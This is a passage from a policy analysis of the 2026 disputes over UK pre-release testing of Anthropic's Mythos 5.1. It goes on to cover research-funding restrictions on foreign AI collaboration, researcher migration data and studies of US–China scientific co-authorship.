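On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its next model, again in a Fable and a Mythos version with different safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1. Vetted specialists could use Mythos 5.1 for sensitive cybersecurity and biology work, but Anthropic said it was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

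The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the new version either. It began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks.

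Anthropic did not explain its decision to keep the model from British pre-release testing. The obvious suspicion was that the US government had asked for it. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after its models misbehaved in British tests that summer, as Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ticong adds that the British institute had tested Mythos 5, even though that model was also limited to selected American organisations.

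The British government avoided criticising the company. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, and that the week before it had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026)). OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so in early September the British could still test at least one very dangerous American model in advance.

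People outside the government disagreed about how much the episode mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called it "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious to base a British AI strategy on the institute for more than two years. In his view, Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

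On 24 September, Politico reported the White House request that American officials test new models first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day and that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, who directs the institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

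One of the official reasons, securing American systems first, makes sense for Mythos 5.1, which few people could use, but less sense for the newest models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). British customers could presumably buy access to these models by the time the request became public. Withholding them from a British government tester therefore protected American systems only if the tester would have received versions with weaker safeguards or inside information about the safeguards.

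On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that Narayan was due to argue the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, a view that Trump largely rejects. If the report is right, Britain regained access without first adopting American policy on regulation. But Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions, and no published terms say how long the access will last. The White House can withdraw access by making a request, so it could do so again without passing a law or publishing its criteria.

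#### Was it already American policy?

Anthropic wrote in June that the British institute and the US government had both red-teamed Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The British also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The official who explained the request to Politico called it the policy "with every new frontier model", which is wrong if it means that Britain always had to wait until after release.

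The claim could be true in a weaker sense if the policy was only that American testers should start first, which would still have left time for the British. Anthropic didn't say in its June statement who started when. But the executive order that asked for early previews came only a week before Fable's launch, after much of that testing must have taken place, so even the weaker version probably doesn't go back far. Most likely, the White House had wanted to go first since about June but didn't apply this strictly to Britain until September. The dates when each institute got access to each model would settle this, and the British institute could publish its own.

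#### How much risk did British testers add?

Supporters of national control argue that each extra recipient of a model makes theft more likely. How much more likely depends on how secure the model already is. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the biggest risk is at the developers themselves, and a British team that sends prompts to a model on the company's own computers adds little to it. Irving is hardly neutral about his former employer. The team's knowledge of weaknesses could also leak, though the American government has not published any case of such a leak.

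### What later testing can still fix

The request lasted 17 days after it became public. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between launch and the reported reversal. Whether this only delayed the test or also cost it its value depends on what the test was for. France's AI institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their result could change, and that question is useful here too.

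| Purpose of the test | Public version, after release | Full access, some weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Help decide whether and how to release the model | Too late | Too late |
| Find ways past the safeguards | Possible, but slower | Possible, though attackers may get there first |
| Measure dangerous abilities | Mostly blocked by safeguards | Same answer, with less warning |
| Improve testing methods | Largely possible | Possible |

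The loss in the first row is real but perhaps small. Testing a model before release can lead its developer to postpone the launch, limit who gets access or strengthen the safeguards. After release, the developer has customers and a reputation to protect, so it has more reason to resist such changes. But an early test doesn't guarantee that the developer will wait for the result. In June, Anthropic launched Fable while British testers were still making progress against its safeguards.

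Developers can often repair safeguards later. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after release in 2025, and in June 2026 the company trained a new filter in less than three weeks. But a late repair can't undo harm already done. The risk of such harm is greatest for a model with many users and an easily found weakness, and smaller for one like Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use.

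Testing a model's public version is a poor way to measure its dangerous abilities. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a question about biology or hacking, the service passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and told the user. A British biologist testing for dangerous knowledge through an ordinary account would mostly have been testing the older model. She would have needed Mythos, or a version of Fable without those safeguards, to test the new one.

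If she gets that version 40 days late, she can still measure the same abilities, but her results are a warning about what attackers will soon be able to do, and that warning becomes less useful as other models catch up. If open models match the leading closed ones after four to seven months, a 40-day delay takes up about a fifth to a third of the time British defenders have to prepare. The model may also soon be out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so a 40-day delay would take up nearly half the time between two such releases.

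The two governments could avoid most of this by testing at the same time. The British institute would get access when the Americans did and agree to share its findings only with the developer and American officials until they had repaired the most important systems. This would address the American concern about repairs better than it would address a concern about leaks, since British testers would still know about the weaknesses. British officials would also have to withhold information that might help protect British hospitals and power stations, which they might reasonably refuse to do for long.

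Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or make users install better safeguards. Yet the White House plans to leave these models out of its review. Allied institutes could offer to test them before release, and an American developer that accepted Britain's offer would not be putting Britain ahead of Washington, since Washington would not be reviewing the model.

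## Funding rules and domestic-research mandates

The government institutes that run joint tests pay their own staff, but university laboratories mostly depend on grants. Public funders increasingly restrict which foreign partners a grant holder may have. Most of these rules concern the partner's employer, so a Chinese citizen at a British university can often join a team that her former colleagues in Beijing cannot.

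### Who may receive the money

The broadest new American rule would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. In a letter of 8 July 2026 titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF announced that it would stop grant holders from using its money for research with any organisation on a set of US government lists, or with that organisation's employees. Senior researchers on a grant could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research money from one while the grant lasted. They and their university would have to certify this when they applied.

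The lists include nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a Science article excerpted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. NSF had previously tried to weigh the risks and benefits of such partnerships, but it concluded that safeguards were not enough for listed organisations. The new rule would apply regardless of the research subject. It would forbid joint papers on missile guidance and also joint papers on how to define an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues would consider among the safest forms of cooperation with a rival.

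The ban is not yet in force. NSF plans to introduce it along with new general guidance on grants, which was still a draft in late November. The agency received more than 3,000 comments on the first version and published a second on 28 October. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biological societies, thanked NSF for tying the ban to specific lists and for letting grant holders continue to attend international conferences and take part in open, reciprocal scientific exchanges. Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF also dropped a plan to align its grant rules with a White House budget office proposal. Research organisations still warn that the restrictions could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*.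 A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Congress), would apply a similar ban to federally funded research in general, but it has not become law.

A narrower rule already applies to foreign talent programmes, through which some governments, including China's, pay researchers abroad. US law classes such a programme as "malign" if it requires something improper in return, such as another employer's intellectual property. Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements* explains that participants in malign programmes cannot be senior personnel on recent NSF grants, and that lead researchers must certify every year that they are not taking part. A Chinese-born lead researcher who has never joined a malign programme only has to complete this certification.

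The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, will not issue a grant that includes a subaward (a share passed to a partner) to any foreign organisation, whether from an allied or a rival country, because it cannot reliably track the money. This could affect a study of whether AI models give dangerous biological advice. A foreign laboratory might still take part at its own expense, but under NIH's *Reminder* (2026), any significant part of a project done abroad counts as a "foreign component" even if no grant money pays for it. Most foreign co-authorship also counts, and some NIH programmes don't allow foreign components at all.

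Horizon Europe is the EU's main research programme. Under the general annexes to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* (2026), an organisation from any country may take part, whether or not it can receive EU funding, subject to further conditions. China is the main exception. According to a summary by Corvinus University in Budapest, organisations established in China or controlled by Chinese organisations cannot join innovation actions, which develop and test new products, and generally cannot join research and innovation actions. AI is one of the named technologies, so an AI safety project would probably be covered. The exclusion would apply to a Chinese-owned company in Munich but not to a Chinese citizen employed by a Munich university.

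Canada's government requires a risk assessment for research partnerships in sensitive technologies, as Caroline Wagner, a science policy researcher at Ohio State University, explains in an article carried by Asia Times. Since May 2024, federal granting agencies have also refused to fund work that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology, such as AI, if a researcher on the grant is affiliated with or supported by a listed foreign institution. This rule probably covers a project to improve RLHF, but it might not cover a study that only measures what existing models do, since such a study does not obviously advance AI.

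In China, the main legal obstacle to a joint safety project may be the rules on sharing data. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad, and rules from 2018 require publicly funded researchers to deposit their data with their own institution before giving it to a foreign journal. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have to find out how its test logs were classified before sharing them abroad.

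Britain has shown that a government can fund AI safety research without any nationality condition. In 2025, UK AISI opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers at any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team in the world could apply, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants were normally between £50,000 and £1 million. A foreign university qualified if it could receive money from its own country's main research funder, as most Chinese universities presumably could.

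AISI checked applicants' legal registration and finances and looked for signs of fraud. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the institute contracted only with the lead applicant's employer, which paid any collaborators and bore the risk of choosing them. This leaves much of the security decision to a university, which may be more cautious than the government would be.

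Britain also benefits, because Institute staff learn about work in progress around the world when they help shortlisted applicants refine their proposals, and the project receives a free licence to use whatever the grant holders invent. So a country can apparently build its own skills without reserving the work for domestic organisations.

The project has closed to applications. AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, but expected to offer other academic grants. Its smaller Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, was also open to foreign academic and non-profit researchers. Canada's institute funds foreign experts through CIFAR.

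| Funder or country | What triggers the rule | Does it cover AI safety? | What a mixed team must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF (planned ban) | A partner on a US government list | Yes, like any other subject | Check every partner and certify |
| NIH | A subaward to any foreign organisation | In health-related projects | Pay foreign partners from another source and report their work |
| Horizon Europe | A partner in China or under Chinese control | Probably, because AI is a named area | Replace that partner |
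| Canada | A listed affiliation and a sensitive technology | If the work aims to advance AI | Confirm that nobody on the team has a listed tie |
| China | Sending certain data abroad | Depends on the data | Have the data classified or deposited first |
| Alignment Project (closed) | No country-based trigger | Funded AI safety specifically | Pass the checks and find a host that accepts the risk |

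### The US–China science agreement

An agreement between two governments gives their public agencies a framework for joint projects, though laboratories can work together without one. The United States and China signed such an agreement in 1979 and renewed it in a much narrower form on 13 December 2024. According to Wagner, the new version limits the topics for joint study, closes off some opportunities for collaboration and adds a procedure for disputes. It also requires reciprocity and closer oversight of project data, according to *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy.

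The agreement leaves little room for AI research. When the two governments signed it, the US State Department said it covered only basic research and would not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government counts AI among these technologies. A joint study of how many questions an evaluation needs might count as basic research, but joint red-teaming of a new model almost certainly would not.

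The Quincy Institute is more hopeful about the agreement than Wagner is, and argues that the two countries could use the new safeguards to continue working together in less sensitive areas. This would require American officials to treat safeguards as a reason to approve projects, and NSF's July 2026 letter suggests that they currently don't. But the agreement's limits do not forbid two universities from working together with their own money, and the governments announced their AI dialogue separately. The agreement's main effect on AI safety is probably that it gives no official help to researchers who want to work with Chinese colleagues.

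### Citizenship inside the institutes

Some of the bodies that evaluate AI models for governments have rules about people's citizenship as well as their employers. The clearest example is the EU's rule for the scientific panel of independent experts that its AI Office can call on. The panel warns the office of serious risks, advises it on how to evaluate models and can carry out evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members and requires at least four-fifths of them to be citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants.

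The European Commission has since recruited all 60 members. People from the rest of the world, including Britain, Canada and the United States, can therefore hold no more than 12 places. This is a mild domestic-research mandate, and the panel probably loses little expertise because of it, since Europe has plenty of AI researchers and the Commission need not appoint anyone unqualified to fill a country's quota. The requirement that members be independent of AI developers may exclude more of the people who know the newest models well than this limit does.

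Britain's institute is part of a government department, so civil service nationality rules apply. These normally admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, along with some Europeans who have the right to stay. A Canadian with permission to work in Britain qualifies, while a Chinese citizen normally does not. The institute has encouraged people who don't meet the standard rules to apply, since it can sometimes make exceptions. These applicants may also need security clearance, which usually requires some years of residence in Britain.

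CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news outlet in Colorado, reported on 12 February 2026 that NIST was introducing a three-year limit for international researchers. An official estimated that about 500 of the nearly 6,000 people at NIST were international guest researchers. Physics Today noted that graduate students would suffer most, because a doctorate often takes five years or longer.

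NIST had not published the policy, and researchers heard about it only by word of mouth. Acting director Craig Burkhardt was to approve each person's access agreement himself, starting on 31 March with people from countries that NIST considered high-risk, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that NIST halt the changes until Congress could decide whether they were necessary.

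On 6 March, Burkhardt told researchers by email that there was no explicit ban on people from any country and no time limit. By then NIST had shortened some contracts, and it did not immediately restore the original dates. One source told the Boulder Reporting Lab that several foreign researchers were leaving as soon as they could. A quantum technology company that relied on NIST's facilities also decided to leave Colorado.

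None of this is direct evidence about AI testing, but a Canadian evaluator with offers from CAISI and the British institute would have reason to wonder whether she could finish a long project at CAISI.

### One application from three laboratories

Suppose university laboratories in Britain, Canada and China want to test whether safeguards in open-weight models work as well in Mandarin and French as in English. They need £600,000 for two years, and the Chinese university is on the American and Canadian lists.

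If the Alignment Project reopened on its old terms, the British university could apply as host, with the other two laboratories as collaborators. All three could take part if the university accepted responsibility for the others and the Chinese laboratory could legally share its data.

Horizon Europe normally requires at least three organisations from different member or associated countries, including one from an EU member state. Britain and Canada are both associated with the relevant part of the programme, so the team could add a French university, but it would have to drop the Chinese laboratory. The others could hire Mandarin speakers to mark the answers, but they would lose whatever the laboratory knew about how Chinese developers build their safeguards.

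If the team applied for a Canadian federal grant, the outcome would depend on whether the project aimed to advance AI. The team could argue that it was only measuring models that anyone can download. If the agency disagreed, it would refuse the grant unless the Chinese researchers left the project.

To get NSF money, the team would need an American university to lead. The British and Canadian laboratories could collaborate, but once the ban took effect, the American university could not truthfully certify a team that included the Chinese laboratory. This would be true even if the Chinese laboratory worked for free, because the ban also covers unpaid collaboration. If the project were about medical advice and the money came from NIH, none of the three foreign laboratories could receive a subaward.

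A Chinese citizen employed by the British laboratory could join the team under any of these funders' rules, as long as she held no post at a listed institution, received no money from one and took no part in a malign talent programme. The team could therefore keep a Chinese researcher even where it had to exclude the Chinese laboratory.

Each country could also pay for its own laboratory's part. This would avoid NIH's ban on subawards, but not NSF's planned ban on collaboration. With an NSF-funded partner, the laboratories might be safest publishing a common set of questions, running the tests separately and comparing results at an open conference. They would learn which safeguards fail in which languages, but if their scores differed, they could not do what the institutes did in 2024 and go through each other's logs to find out why.

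### Written bans and caution

The researchers who left NIST after Burkhardt's email did so because they didn't trust the institute to let them finish their work, not because a written ban required it. Such caution can end collaborations that the rules permit, and it can continue after officials withdraw the rule that caused it.

NSF's planned ban could make universities cautious too. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the July letter did not define research collaboration, so it might cover joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. A university that recklessly signed a false certificate could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. A joint paper is worth little to a university compared with the risk of losing its federal funding, so it may avoid all Chinese partners, listed or not. Steptoe advised universities to have a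 central office review grant applications instead of leaving them to individual academics. Law firms profit from such worries, but universities were acting on them. The University of Rochester told its researchers to review planned collaborations, including those with its former employees, before the ban took effect.

The named lists and the protection for open exchanges in the October revision should reduce some of this uncertainty. They will not help with caution in China, where, according to the Quincy Institute, some research groups now avoid American partners by choice because working with them could damage their careers.

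Lists of funded projects leave out collaborations stopped by bans or caution, so they can't show how much of the loss each caused. To measure this, a funder would need to record every application's subject, each partner's institution and country, whether any partner was on a restricted list, and the reason for any refusal. It would also need to label AI safety projects, which might otherwise be filed under computer science, security or health.

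With such records, researchers could measure caution by looking at partners the ban does not cover. For example, if yearly AI applications naming a Chinese partner fell from 90 to 0 for listed institutions and from 10 to 4 for unlisted ones after the ban, the ban would probably explain the first drop, and caution might explain the second. A similar fall in applications with British partners would suggest another cause. Since nearly all Chinese institutions are on the lists, the unlisted group would be small and the estimate rough.

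University research offices could provide better evidence by counting the partners whom applicants removed before submitting a proposal and recording which rule worried the applicants. Publication records can also help, because funders' disclosure forms probably miss some foreign links. In October 2026 Digital Science, a company that sells research data, reported that researchers' short-term ties may fall outside American disclosure rules. However, publication records omit projects that researchers were too afraid to start.

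To learn whether reserving money for domestic researchers builds lasting capacity, a funder could award some grants through a domestic competition and others through an open one. Five years later, it could check how many recipients in its own country were still working on AI safety and whether other institutes used their methods. Britain could start by publishing where the Alignment Project's money went and which funded teams later worked with the British institute.

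## Where researchers work and with whom they publish

Researchers who are too wary to apply for a grant still have jobs and publish, so data on careers and papers can show how people respond when governments tighten their rules. Almost all of the data covers AI or science as a whole, so any conclusions about AI safety are inferences.

### Where leading researchers trained and where they work

The best-known tracker is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It uses authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, as a sample of the top fifth of the field. It treats the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives more detail from the same data. The 2019 sample had 675 people.

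| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about a third even though the American share fell, and the number working in China grew almost fivefold. By 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

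Sheehan and Zhuang also looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at one, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so the years of tension seem to have made little difference to this group. But they were among the world's most employable AI researchers, and less prominent ones may have found it harder to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about the next generation, because a larger share of talented Chinese researchers seem never to come to the United States.

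China can also train leading researchers itself. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China.

### Recent flows, and a misleading headline

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) has newer data on movement, drawn from the company Zeki's records of people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. In 2025, 220,520 of these people were in the United States, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. The report's figures for net flow (arrivals minus departures) seem to be monthly averages. The US figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so if they are monthly, the United States still gained about 310 people in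 2025. Net flow that year was 5.2 for Britain, close to zero for France and −2.4 for Germany. For the eight EU countries in the data combined, it was about −1.2.

The online summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), has a more dramatic headline, an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. But the chapter's only mobility figures are for net flow, which also depends on how many people leave. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave in one year, the net gain is 300. If 1,000 arrive and 970 leave the next year, the net gain falls by 90 per cent although arrivals are unchanged.

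The figures are also poor evidence about restrictions on Chinese researchers, because the dataset leaves out talent in China. India had the largest net loss in 2025, though its loss had shrunk sharply towards the end of the period. Part of the American decline may be due to Indian researchers staying at home or returning. MacroPolo had already found that a fifth of leading Indian researchers had stayed in India by 2022, whereas nearly all worked abroad in 2019.

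Some policy articles quote figures that don't match the original trackers. Just Security, for example, credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 per cent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had studied in China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States. Both figures appear on an unsigned web page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled Version 3.0. The original tracker had already put the China-educated share at 47 per cent in 2022, and only 56 per cent of the China-educated authors at American institutions in 2019. The 38 per cent seems to come from an older Paulson Institute study, where, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, it was the China-educated share of top researchers at American organisations.

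The unsigned page also says that 11 per cent of China-educated researchers stay in China, down from 16 per cent in 2019, but the original figure for 2019 was 37 per cent. It lists 3,587 accepted papers for NeurIPS 2024, whereas a WIRED analysis counted 4,497. The retention figures make China look unable to keep its researchers, and anyone who believed them would overestimate how much the United States could weaken Chinese AI by recruiting those researchers.

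### What happened to American scientists with Chinese partners

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. In August 2018 the director of NIH, the medical research funder, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support for their scientists. By July 2021 the NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Several groups of researchers have since tried to measure the effect on scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues.

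*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of life scientists who led research groups in the United States. The treated group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. If the investigations hurt work with China, the treated group should have declined relative to the comparison group after 2018, even if both were changing for other reasons.

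The raw averages illustrate this method, called difference-in-differences. Comparison scientists' papers from each year between 2015 and 2018 had collected 114 citations on average, and those from each year between 2019 and 2021 had collected 48, mainly because newer papers have had less time to be cited. If the treated scientists' citations had fallen in the same proportion, they would have gone from 384 to about 161. They fell to 147, which is 9 per cent below that. After adjusting for each scientist's earlier record and for ethnicity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at about 10 per cent. The number of papers the treated scientists had in the main biomedical database fell by only about 2 per cent.

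The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money or on Chinese partners. Both facts count against the pandemic as an explanation, even though it cut China off for longer than most countries. The treated scientists' other collaborations did not make up for the loss. The team interviewed twelve scientists, who described losing funding, students and access to Chinese laboratories. Most were reluctant to start new projects with China.

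The study covers only the life sciences, and it can't show whether the treated scientists' work got worse or other people became less willing to cite it. Its evidence on joint papers is weaker than its evidence on citations because Jia and colleagues chose the comparison group partly for having published nothing with researchers in China up to 2018. That group's number of joint papers could only rise afterwards, while the treated group's could fall just because old projects ended. The investigations also seem to have affected many more people than they targeted. Scientists at universities with publicly reported cases did no worse than scientists elsewhere, which could mean that fear was widespread or that something else was hurting work with China everywhere.

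*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to AI because it covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole. The study matched 6,926 American scientists, who each had at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all from other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. Their total funding fell by 10.8 per cent, though that estimate is less certain.

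By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the treated group had also stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the comparison group. These exits were concentrated in areas including engineering and computing. Other scientists changed subject, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new and old papers. Changing subject generally softened the loss of funding, but not for scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers, or those in the most sensitive fields.

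The funding figures count grants that scientists won, so they can't show whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists submitted fewer. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to think scientists submitted fewer. Its survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities found general fear and anxiety, which led respondents to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants.

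#### Fear that came before the rules

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that many changes in scientists' behaviour began around 2016, when hostile rhetoric about China increased during the American presidential campaign. This timing suggests that scientists were not just reacting to particular rules. The researchers used public CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019 and inferred ethnicity from names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme and 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. In a separate set of publication data, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive. Researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no decline.

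The changes also affected people the enforcement was unlikely to target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people who were probably Chinese American. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, although visa rules are the same in every state. Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy alone can't explain the pattern and that perceived hostility discouraged people. The method is limited because names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity and the CVs come only from people who chose to post complete ones.

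Together, the three studies are good evidence that American hostility towards work with China reduced that work and harmed the researchers who did it. They are weaker evidence about the effect of any single rule, because the rhetoric, prosecutions, visa limits and funding inquiries came at about the same time. If fear caused much of the damage, withdrawing a rule may not bring the researchers back. None of the studies covers an allied country, and a British biologist who loses access to an American model may react quite differently.

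### What a fall in joint papers can show

Papers co-written by American and Chinese scientists, across all fields, fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute. Between 2017 and 2024, American papers with EU partners grew by 21 per cent and those with Indian partners nearly doubled, so the fall was specific to China. American restrictions may be a cause, but these figures don't establish that.

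However, other things changed too. The pandemic stopped most travel, and in late 2025 flights between the United States and China were still below 30 per cent of their earlier level. In 2020 the Chinese government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. Chinese laboratories also improved, so they needed American partners less. The number of joint papers peaked in 2017, before the China Initiative and the NIH letter. Since papers often take years to appear, some of the early decline must have come from decisions scientists made well before the investigations.

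International collaboration can also decline without any rule about China. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* reports that the share of NIH-funded papers with at least one co-author from any foreign country peaked at 34.1 per cent in 2018 and had fallen to 31.9 per cent by 2023. The studies with comparison groups are therefore more informative than a graph of joint papers.

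The trend in joint American and Chinese AI research depends on the measure. An older analysis by ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, found that the number of joint AI papers was still growing by about 3 per cent, while the number in other fields fell. But Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that AI partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019 and that joint papers have become a smaller share of the total.

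Knight's WIRED article *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* found that 141 of the papers in 2025 involved both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent, but their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent because the total number of papers grew faster. If Chinese universities publish more papers on their own, the joint share falls even if no partnership ends.

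Countries like Britain do not seem to be replacing the United States as China's main partner in AI research. In 2023, MERICS, a German research institute on China, ranked Britain second to the United States for AI papers written with Chinese co-authors. However, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany integrate with American AI research but not with Chinese. Both findings can be true if the later study adjusts for each country's total output, because two countries that publish a lot will write many papers together even when neither favours the other.

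### How much of this applies to AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues provide the best figures on safety research specifically. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, and it was still first when they published in 2025. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author. No study seems to have tested whether a restriction reduced the number of joint safety papers, and these figures predate the rules and disputes of 2026.

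A ban on foreign co-authors would therefore leave most published American safety research untouched, and the first partnerships to end would be those with China. That loss could still be significant, because a few joint papers may contain knowledge of Chinese models that Americans can't easily get elsewhere. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of collaboration on red-teaming. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards together in 2025, and that work may never appear in a database of academic papers. If the White House had kept British testers away from new models for a year, the number of joint papers might hardly have changed.

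The effects may be smaller in safety research than in AI as a whole, because private foundations pay for much of the US–China dialogue on AI safety, while the scientists whom Li and colleagues studied lost mainly federal money. But they may also be larger, because red-teaming deals with weapons and hacking, which officials watch closely. A Chinese-born researcher who studies how models deceive people may have little to fear from the rules themselves, but Flynn and colleagues' results suggest that she may worry anyway.

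### Visas and the NeurIPS dispute

In 2018 the State Department shortened some visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long renewal delays that left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. But Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in refusals of the main student visa for Chinese applicants in those years. The fall in enrolment therefore probably came mostly from people who didn't apply or chose to go elsewhere. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

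Sometimes an organisation restricts Chinese researchers more than the law requires. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook saying they would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database listing dozens of Chinese organisations, and the ban would have excluded companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

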